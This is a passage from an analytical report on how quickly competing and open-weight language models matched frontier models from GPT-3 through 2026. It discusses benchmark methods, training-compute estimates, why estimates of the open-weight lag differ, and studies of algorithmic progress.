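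Google presented PaLM 2 as a rival to GPT-4 by choosing favorable comparisons. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, notes that Google stressed WinoGrande and DROP, two tests on which PaLM 2 was slightly ahead, and suggests that Google avoided tests such as MMLU, on which PaLM 2 was behind. The survey gives PaLM 2's MMLU score as 81.2, five points below GPT-4's, even though that score is probably for a version with extra fine-tuning.

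Claude 2 came closer on some skills. It solved 70.0 percent of the HumanEval programming tasks, three points more than OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But that lead amounts to only about five of the 164 tasks, and OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after March. On MMLU, Claude 2 was eight points behind GPT-4 even though it wrote out its reasoning, which usually raises scores.

Inflection AI's experience shows that money alone could do little in a few months. The start-up raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI debuts new flagship Inflection-2 LLM trained on 5,000 H100 chips* (2023). On 22 November, it announced its new model in *Inflection-2* (2023) and claimed that it was the second most capable language model in the world. The claim was defensible on exams and factual questions, but on the coding benchmark HumanEval, Inflection-2 scored 44.5 percent, below GPT-3.5's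 48.1 percent. The company said that code and mathematics had not been an explicit focus of training.

Grok-1, from Elon Musk's new company xAI, was further behind on MMLU but much better at programming, scoring 63.2 percent. None of the four models came near GPT-4 on both tests.

### Gemini Ultra's 90 percent

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 90.04 percent, compared with 89.8 for the experts and 86.4 for GPT-4, which held the previous record. But GPT-4 answered each question once, after seeing five examples, while Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times.

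Google called its method *uncertainty-routed chain of thought*. The model writes 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. If $a^*$ is the most common answer and $v$ the share of the 32 samples that reach it, the final answer is

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} a^* & \text{if } v \ge \tau,\\ \text{the model's direct answer} & \text{if } v < \tau. \end{cases}$$

The direct answer is the model's most likely answer when it doesn't write out any reasoning. Google chose the threshold $\tau$ individually for each model, using a separate set of questions. The idea is that when the 32 samples disagree a lot, reasoning may make the answer less accurate.

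In an appendix, Google applied three methods to both models. The last row adds the scores that each developer obtained with five examples.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Google's combined method | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini by 2.7 |
| Five examples, developers' own tests | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |

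So Gemini Ultra won by one method out of four, the one that Google had invented. This doesn't make the 90 percent meaningless. Suppose the direct answer alone was right on a share $x$ of the questions. Both methods were then right on $84 - x$ percent, and voting alone was right on $85 - (84 - x) = 1 + x$ percent. The combined method can only be right where at least one of the two is, so

$$(84 - x) + x + (1 + x) = 85 + x \ge 90,$$

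and $x$ must be at least 5. Gemini Ultra therefore had the right answer available by one route but not the other on at least 11 percent of the questions, and its own consistency was a good guide to which route to trust. For GPT-4, the same trick added nothing to simple voting.

A user who asks a question once gets performance closer to the first row, where the models scored about the same. The combined method also needs over 30 times as much computation per question. The MMLU results suggest that Gemini Ultra had about the same knowledge as GPT-4 and gained more from repeated attempts.

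Google's other tests gave similar results. In November 2023, its researchers ran GPT-4 themselves through OpenAI's service on several benchmarks. Gemini Ultra won by 0.3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 0.5 on the difficult reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and by 0.6 on translation. In programming, it led by 7.4 points on HumanEval, but that comparison used OpenAI's figure from March. It led by only one point on Natural2Code, a new test that Google wrote so that the answers would not be on the web.

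Gemini Ultra had a slightly clearer advantage with images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, it scored 59.4 percent in a single attempt, compared with 56.8 percent for GPT-4. Overall, Google matched GPT-4 nine months after GPT-4's release, or eleven months after if measured to when the public could use Gemini Ultra.

### Google's alarm and the merger of its laboratories

ChatGPT had alarmed Google before GPT-4 appeared. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress.

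The credits in *Gemini* confirm that Google Brain and DeepMind worked together. Jeffrey Dean, from Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, from DeepMind, shared the overall technical lead, and contributors came from many other parts of the company. Google trained the model on its own chips in several data centres at once. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at $5.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4.

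The merger plausibly made Gemini arrive sooner, but this is an inference, because nobody can observe how long the two laboratories would have taken without merging. They had previously trained separate large models, Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind and PaLM at Google, and either would have found it harder to staff and supply a training run of Gemini's size alone. PaLM 2 came out only three weeks after the merger, so Google must have built it before the laboratories combined.

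DeepMind finished training Gopher only seven months after GPT-3 was published, but held it back until about 18 months after GPT-3. Google announced Gemini Ultra nine months after GPT-4, half the earlier lag. If Gopher is dated from the end of its training, this rough comparison shows Google no faster at building a rival in 2023 than DeepMind had been in 2020, though certainly more willing to show the result.

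### Claude 3 Opus takes first place

Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, ten days before the first anniversary of GPT-4's release. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Opus scored 86.8 percent on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, against 86.4 for GPT-4 and 83.7 for Gemini Ultra. The 0.4-point lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, but Opus led by much more on some other tests. It scored 84.9 percent to GPT-4's 67.0 on HumanEval, and 50.4 percent to 35.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

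Most of those GPT-4 figures were a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version. Meta later published scores for OpenAI's January 2024 version of GPT-4. That version scored 86.6 percent on HumanEval and 64.5 on MATH, slightly above Opus's 84.9 and 60.1, but trailed Opus on MMLU with 85.1. Opus had clearly overtaken the GPT-4 of March 2023 and was about level with the version OpenAI was selling when Opus came out.

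Votes in the Chatbot Arena support this. Versions of GPT-4 had held first place there since about 10 May 2023, according to HITB's *Claude 3 surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the first time* (2024). They lost it to Opus on 26 March 2024, a little over a year after GPT-4's release. MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking* reports that Opus led by 1253 to 1251. A two-point lead implies that Opus would win 50.3 percent of comparisons, so the two models were practically tied.

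By 12 April 2024, OpenAI had retaken the lead in the Chatbot Arena with a new version of GPT-4, although Claude 3 Opus stayed ahead on requests of more than 500 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

Other followers arrived at almost the same time. On 8 March, Willison (2024) listed four models in GPT-4's class, up from none a month earlier: Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5. The list was generous to some of them, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 81.9 percent on MMLU with five examples. The list also left out Gemini Ultra.

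OpenAI's rivals had an easier time catching up because its models improved little in this period. SemiAnalysis argues that OpenAI built GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on reasoning models, and it released the first in September 2024. If it had put the same effort into a stronger non-reasoning model in 2023, its rivals might have matched the original GPT-4 on the same dates but still been well behind OpenAI.

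### What Llama 3.1 405B cost to train

Meta caught up with GPT-4 four months after Anthropic did, but it made its model free to download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper of 23 July, reports that the largest model beat the January version of GPT-4 on MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K, MATH and GPQA. It was a few points behind the best closed models of that summer. On MMLU, it scored 87.3 percent, compared with 89.1 for GPT-4o and 89.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

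Meta got there with a very large training run. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

| Model | Training compute ($10^{25}$ FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.08 | parameters and tokens |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 | reported by the developer |
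| GPT-4 | 2.1 | estimated from chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | parameters and tokens |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 | estimated from chips and test scores |

Meta used 45 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 as it had used for its largest model a year earlier, and 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The second ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Inflection AI claimed that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. If that is correct, and Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, then GPT-4 used at least $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Llama 3.1 would still be well above that minimum.

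Epoch AI also lists Claude 3 Opus, at $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, but it estimated that number from the model's test scores, so the number can't show that Anthropic matched GPT-4 with less compute.

Meta trained on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that speed the run would take

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{16{,}384 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

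or 67 days, and 26 million chip-hours. Even at an assumed $2 an hour, less than Google's standard price for the much slower A100 in 2022, this comes to about $53 million, more than ten times the cost of Llama 2 70B. The run was also hard to keep going, with faulty chips alone interrupting it at least 148 times.

By the time Meta copied GPT-3 in 2022, better chips and software had cut the cost of the final training run by a factor of about seven. To catch up with GPT-4, however, Meta probably used more compute than OpenAI had. Its engineers chose a standard design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable at this scale. They attribute the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to the larger run.

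Developers were already finding ways to reach GPT-4's level with less compute. Llama 3.1 70B used about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4. It scored 83.6 percent on MMLU, just under three points below the GPT-4 of March 2023, and was well ahead of it on HumanEval with 80.5. But Meta had used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the 70B model, so part of the smaller model's quality depended on a much larger training run.

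Five months after Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's composite, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o and 86 for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could have matched GPT-4 for much less money by waiting until training took less compute, but it would then have trailed GPT-4 by at least 21 months instead of 16.

Most of the 16 months passed before the main training run began, while Meta assembled the data and the computing cluster and decided on a run of this size. The run needed only about ten weeks at full speed. Meta's training data ran to the end of 2023, so the company was still collecting text more than nine months after GPT-4's release.

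### Two forecasts that the leaders would stay ahead

In spring 2023, Sernau predicted in his "no moat" memo that leads would vanish, while the heads of two leading developers predicted that leads would last.

Anthropic told investors in a fundraising document that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of development (AIwire, 2023, citing TechCrunch). The company, founded by former OpenAI staff, was itself a follower at the time. It was seeking $300 million, and its forecast gave investors a reason not to wait.

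The forecast is about what happens after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it is too early to know for certain whether it is right, but the evidence so far is mostly against it. SemiAnalysis found that the open-weight Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, after 4.8 months, and that GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. These results come from one set of tests. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 had a higher score.

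On a narrower reading, Anthropic expected a small group of companies to pull away from everyone else. That prediction has held up better, at least commercially. SemiAnalysis describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly under growing pressure from open-weight models. But the order within the group changed. By May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing OpenAI as "playing catch-up", and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, above the $852 billion that OpenAI had announced in March. Investors' valuations don't measure capability, but OpenAI's early lead didn't prevent Anthropic from catching up.

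Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the other forecast in India in June 2023. An investor asked him how Indian start-ups could build a substantial foundation model (a large general-purpose model like GPT-4). According to Zee News, Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was their job to try anyway. Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit* notes that the question was about a small team with $10 million. When Altman returned in February 2025, he said that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pretrained models.

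The remark was proved wrong as a claim about all competitors within ten months, when Claude 3 Opus took first place in the Arena. It was much more accurate as an answer to the question he was asked, because a single training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about five times the hypothetical team's whole budget.

Altman's word "hopeless" was too strong for a team content to stay behind the frontier. One month after he spoke, Meta released Llama 2 70B, which scored about the same as GPT-3.5 on exams and whose final run would have cost no more than $5 million. By December 2024, $10 million would have paid for the final run of a model better than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3's compute, for example, comes to about $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour and the speed Meta got from its H100s. A new team would also have had to pay for salaries, failed experiments and the years of practice that DeepSeek's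 engineers already had.

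## How long the lag was on average, and why the estimates differ

Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4 with an open-weight model, yet Epoch AI puts the average lag between January 2023 and October 2025 at about three months. Other studies of many models give figures from two months to a year. The estimates differ mainly because the studies use different start and end points to measure the lag, and because followers look closer to the leaders on some tests than on others.

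### The main studies

Ben Cottier, who had studied the spread of GPT-3, led an early study of this kind for Epoch AI. His team compared hundreds of notable models released since 2018 by training compute and scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In November 2024 he told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones, "but with a lag of about one year".

Epoch AI then switched to its Capabilities Index (ECI) and, in October 2025, measured the lag at every score level that both closed and open-weight models had reached. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in score averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

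For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI instead took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

Another 2026 analysis applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks and produced about 110 usable measurements of the lag. Nine of the benchmarks were public and eight were private, meaning outsiders can't see the questions. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

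SemiAnalysis divided the years since 2022 into three periods, chose separate tests for each, and measured how long open-weight models took to pass that period's first leading closed model. GPT-3.5 stayed ahead for almost 20 months, OpenAI's o1-preview for 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 4.8 months, so the lag roughly halved from each period to the next.

Two studies cover only cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months, based on a version of the ECI for cyber tests, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but it only matched a model almost seven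 months old in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

| Data | Period | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of models, several tests | 2018 to 2024 | date when open models matched closed ones | about 12 |
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | average over score levels | 3.5 |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | average over days | 4 |
| 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | thresholds, dated to the follower | 4–6 |
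| 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | thresholds, dated to the follower | 8–10 |
| Separate tests for each period | 2022 to 2026 | time to pass the period's first leader | about 20, then 8.5, then 4.8 |
| AISI's cyber tests | to July 2026 | age of the closed model matched | 4–7 |
| Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | age of the closed models matched | 6–7 |

### How the same release gives 16 months and two months

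The three-month average is compatible with the 16 months for GPT-4, and the scores of five models are enough to see why. These scores come from Epoch AI's October 2025 version of the ECI.

| Date | Model | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | closed | 126.0 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | closed | 126.8 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | closed | 128.4 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 130.0 |
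| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 128.1 |

Looking forward, the follower, Llama 3.1 405B, arrived 497 days (16.3 months) after GPT-4 and 141 days (4.6 months) after Claude 3 Opus. Looking backward from Llama 3.1 405B, the first closed model to score at least 128.1 was GPT-4o, which had come out only 71 days earlier, a lag of 2.3 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also gets 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, using a different index, produced by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

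The backward figure is so short because the best closed score rose by only 2.4 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A follower that passed GPT-4 had therefore almost matched the best closed models released since.

Averaging over score levels produces a similarly small number. Between 126.0 and 126.8, the first closed model was Claude 3 Opus, and the lag was 4.6 months. Between 126.8 and 128.1, it was GPT-4o, and the lag was 2.3 months. The average over the whole range is

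$$\frac{0.8 \times 4.6 + 1.3 \times 2.3}{0.8 + 1.3} \approx 3.2 \text{ months}.$$

This kind of average weights each lag by how many points of score it covers, regardless of how long the leader was ahead. GPT-4's 16.3-month lag adds nothing to the average because it applies only at a score of exactly 126.0. Extending the range down to scores that GPT-4 was the first to reach would bring in lags of a year or more. The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how long people waited for an open-weight model that matched GPT-4.

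### When a follower counts as level

Epoch AI counts a follower as level unless the leader is significantly better. This rule also shortens its averages, because the scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI lists the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, and several closed models have scores in that range. If Epoch AI had required the follower's estimated score to be strictly higher, its 2026 average would have been six months instead of four.

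By the same rule, there was no gap for part of 2024. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The same Meta model was therefore 16 months, 2.3 months or zero months behind, depending on how the lag is defined.

A lag also keeps growing after the follower's release, until a better follower appears. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Much of the difference between the two cyber estimates may have the same cause. In the cyber version of the ECI, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart counted from those releases to October. But GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when SemiAnalysis discussed it. At that point GPT-5.4 was only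 about five and a half months old and GPT-5.5 about four months old.

A gap measured on a single date can mislead even more when releases come close together. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.7 ECI points behind OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also found o1 ahead of Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 points on a set of difficult science questions and by 29 on competition mathematics. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the ECI gap fell to 3.0 points, 25 days after it had stood at 9.7.

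### The lag in 2023

The studies' estimates for the leading models of 2023 are much closer together than their headline numbers. GPT-4 led for that whole year, and Epoch AI estimated that an open-weight model matched it after 14 months by one method and 16 months by another. The earlier one-year estimate was based largely on the same case.

The score gap was also large. When Llama 2 70B came out in July 2023, it was 12.8 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch AI's May 2026 version of the index. In November, Yi-34B was 8.6 points behind. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, so the gap in late 2023 was similar in score, though not in time.

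These early scores are uncertain. The interval for GPT-4's March 2023 version runs from 121.5 to 134.0, and the version OpenAI released that June scores 121.8, about four points below March's. Llama 3 70B passed the June version in April 2024, after only ten months, but that lag is still about three times the headline average.

SemiAnalysis found a bigger difference between 2023 and the period that followed. Llama 2 70B started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's composite score, while R1, the first open-weight challenger of the next period, started 12.1 points behind o1. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis used different tests in each period.

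The 17-benchmark analysis is least reliable for this period because some of its 2023 and 2024 scores come from the developers themselves. It finds that the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025, so it was longer in 2023. The two cyber studies give no lag for 2023.

### Public and private tests

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of test can matter. The model came out on 26 December 2024.

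| Measure | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 version | o1-preview or o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.4 |
| SemiAnalysis composite | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 9.8 |

The last row comes from yaroslavvb, who tracked 324 open models, and shows the longest lag found among the releases that set a new open record. Part of the reason may be that Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index as models improve, and tests chosen for 2026 models may not distinguish well between 2024 models. Raschka used the firm's Progress Index instead because it puts old and new models on one scale.

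The most consistent difference is between public and private tests, with the 17-benchmark analysis finding lags almost twice as long on private ones. The obvious explanation is that developers train on the public questions or very similar ones, and that followers seem to do this more than leaders. Results on GSM1k, a set of fresh arithmetic problems, had already suggested this for some open-weight families. Epoch AI thinks its own four-month estimate is too low for the same reason.

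But leaked and targeted questions may not account for the whole difference, because some private tests are biased the other way and make the lag look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. Bugs or poor settings at such a company can make the model perform slightly worse than the developer's own version. The private tests are not perfectly private either. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send them through the closed developers' own services to test those models. If either kind of access helped the closed models, they passed thresholds earlier than they should have.

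The two groups of tests also measure different skills. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis are private, so their lags could be longer because they test reasoning or because they are private. The overall trend was similar in both groups, which makes it less likely that the trend in either group is just noise.

The public figure of four to six months is probably too short for unfamiliar work, and the private figure of eight to ten may be somewhat too long. Epoch AI measured a lag between the two, of about seven months, in its test of spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture. It also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which the leading closed models did best. The trial was small, but it suggests that the lag in everyday work is no shorter than the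 benchmarks imply.

### Other biases in the estimates

Self-reported scores mostly shorten the measured lag. About 70 percent of the GSM8K scores in the 17-benchmark analysis come from developers' own technical reports, which use different numbers of worked examples in the prompts. Most of the MMLU scores are also self-reported. A follower can choose prompts that suit its model and compare the result with an old figure for the leader, as Mistral AI did when it compared Mixtral with the GPT-3.5 of March 2023. Leaders can also make their own models look better, so this bias is less certain than the one from leaked questions.

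If nobody tested the first model that would have passed a threshold, the estimate uses a later one instead. The lag then looks too long if the untested model was open-weight and too short if it was closed. The 17-benchmark analysis excluded measurements where this seemed likely. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made the first decision on each measurement, and the human researchers overruled it in several cases, always to keep one it had rejected.

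The ECI has the same weakness. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and noted that this probably made the current gap look larger than it was.

Unreleased closed models make the lag look too short. GPT-4, which was released seven months after it was trained, is not the only example. SemiAnalysis estimates that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. A follower's own delay makes the lag look too long, but SemiAnalysis assumes that the leading American companies spend more time on safety testing than Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI do.

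Luck usually makes the lag look too long, because it favours the side with more models in the test, which is usually the closed one. Suppose five closed models and one open model are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five will then score on average

$$1.16 \times 2 \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

above its true level. If the leaders improve by 2 points a month, this creates a false lag of a little over a month. Real closed models differ in quality, so the effect is normally smaller.

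The errors that make the lag look too short are probably larger than those that make it look too long. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens Epoch AI's 2026 estimate by half, and moving from public to private tests almost doubles the lag in the 17-benchmark analysis. Lucky scores and slightly faulty hosting are unlikely to have such large effects. So estimates of three or four months for recent open-weight models are more likely to be too low than too high.

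### Chinese followers

The estimated lag also depends on which models count as followers. When the 17-benchmark analysis included only Chinese open-weight models, the lags before July 2024 were notably longer than for open models as a whole. From Llama 3.1 onward, they were about the same, with a few exceptions.

This fits the cases of 2023, when the American company Meta and the French company Mistral AI released several of the strongest open-weight models, so leaving them out made a difference. Afterwards, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI set most of the records for open-weight models.

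Epoch AI compared all Chinese models, open and closed, with American ones. Every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average is twice the 3.5-month lag for open-weight models over almost the same period. American and French open models must account for part of the difference, because they kept the open-weight lag down before July 2024.

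By the end of 2026, Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in open-weight models. On 3 December, Raschka estimated that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models and that the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American company or agency that can't use Chinese models is therefore almost three months further behind than the 93-day lag suggests.

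People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### The trend from 2022 to 2026

Open-weight models clearly caught up faster after 2024 than before. Nobody could download a model better than GPT-3 until LLaMA leaked, about 33 months after GPT-3 came out. GPT-4 stayed ahead of open-weight models for 14 to 16 months. R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores in 4.3 months, and the lag on SemiAnalysis's stricter composite was 8.5 months. Estimates of the typical lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months. No plausible correction for leaked tests or lenient matching would make these lags as long as those for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

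The evidence is much weaker for SemiAnalysis's claim that the lag halves from one period to the next. The claim rests on three lags, and each depends on which closed model it is measured from. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last leader of the first period, after 7.5 months. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Measuring from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 makes the sequence 7.5, 8.5 and 6 months, which is almost flat. SemiAnalysis had a consistent reason for choosing the first leader of each period, but a trend that depends so heavily on that choice is a weak basis for forecasting.

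Estimates differ on whether the lag has grown or shrunk since January 2025. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it had grown since R1, while yaroslavvb found that it had shrunk from almost 10 months to 2–3.5 months. In AISI's cyber tests, the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert puts the lag at about 6 months and "holding steady". He finds even that surprising, given how much more computing power and data the top American laboratories have.

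Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but that isn't enough to show that the lag grew. Four months is well within the uncertainty interval of the first estimate, and Epoch AI averaged over score levels in one study and over days in the other.

Forecasting by extending a trend on a single index is risky. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post on an AI vendor's blog, extended the falling line on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to zero. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a lag of 93 days on the firm's Progress Index.

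## What the cases share and what set the speed of catching up

Followers took between four months and almost two years to catch up with the leading models of this period. They had very different resources, as the table shows.

| Leader | Follower | Ability compared | Lag in months | What the follower had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher | general language tests | 7 to the end of training, 18 to publication | ample money and chips, a team already at work |
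| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | GPT-3's own tests (slightly worse) | 23 | ample money, GPT-3's published settings, open tools |
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion | photorealism (close) | 4 | a start-up's money, its developers' own method, public images, OpenAI's CLIP |
| DALL-E 2 | SDXL | prompt following | about 15 | the same method, a larger model |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna | style of answers | 4 | a few hundred dollars, LLaMA's weights, ChatGPT's outputs |
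| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | multiple-choice exams | under 8 | ample money, the published Chinchilla rule |
| GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | user votes | about 12 | a start-up's money, founders from Meta and DeepMind |
| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | exams, mathematics, images | 9 | ample money, its own chips, no published method |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | most tests, user votes | 12 | investors' money, founders from OpenAI |
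| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | exams, programming, mathematics | 16 | ample money, 16,384 H100 chips |
| o1-preview | R1 | some reasoning scores | 4.3 | its own base model, possibly American models' outputs |

Money alone doesn't explain who caught up fastest. LMSYS spent $300 on fine-tuning and came close to ChatGPT's style after four months, while Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, took 23 months to copy GPT-3. The fastest followers had either started before the leader's release or built on finished work. Rombach's group had published latent diffusion four months before DALL-E 2 appeared, LMSYS started from LLaMA, and DeepSeek already had V3 when it released R1.

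In both of Meta's long lags, behind GPT-3 and behind GPT-4, most of the time passed before the main training run started.

### How fast training became cheaper

Reaching a given ability becomes cheaper as better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations a developer needs and better chips reduce the price of each operation.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of the first trend. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a version of DeepMind's loss formula in which each parameter and each training token counts for a little more every year. Suppose the parameters needed for a given loss halve every $T_N$ months and the tokens every $T_D$ months. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it halves every

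$$T_C = \frac{1}{1/T_N + 1/T_D} \text{ months}.$$

Halving times of 24 and 13 months, for example, give a combined halving time of 8.4 months. The paper's estimate for compute is also 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 2.7 each year.

The true uncertainty is larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a wider interval for the same study, based on updated data: 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or halving times of 2 to 20 months. The method also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at a given date, and it can't distinguish better algorithms from better data.

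Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. The rate from 2024 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual improvements removed and found that, combined, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

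At the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that the transformer saved a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400.$$

This is less than a sixth of 22,000 and implies a halving time of about 11 months. It is also a long extrapolation, because their largest runs used about $10^{18}$ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the budget they assume for 2023.

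If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new algorithms gave the followers of 2022 and 2023 less help than the overall trend suggests. The transformer had been public since 2017 and the Chinchilla rule since March 2022, so leaders and followers could both use them. The compute savings are also largest for developers who can already afford large training runs. For a run of $10^{16}$ operations, all the progress since 2012 may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

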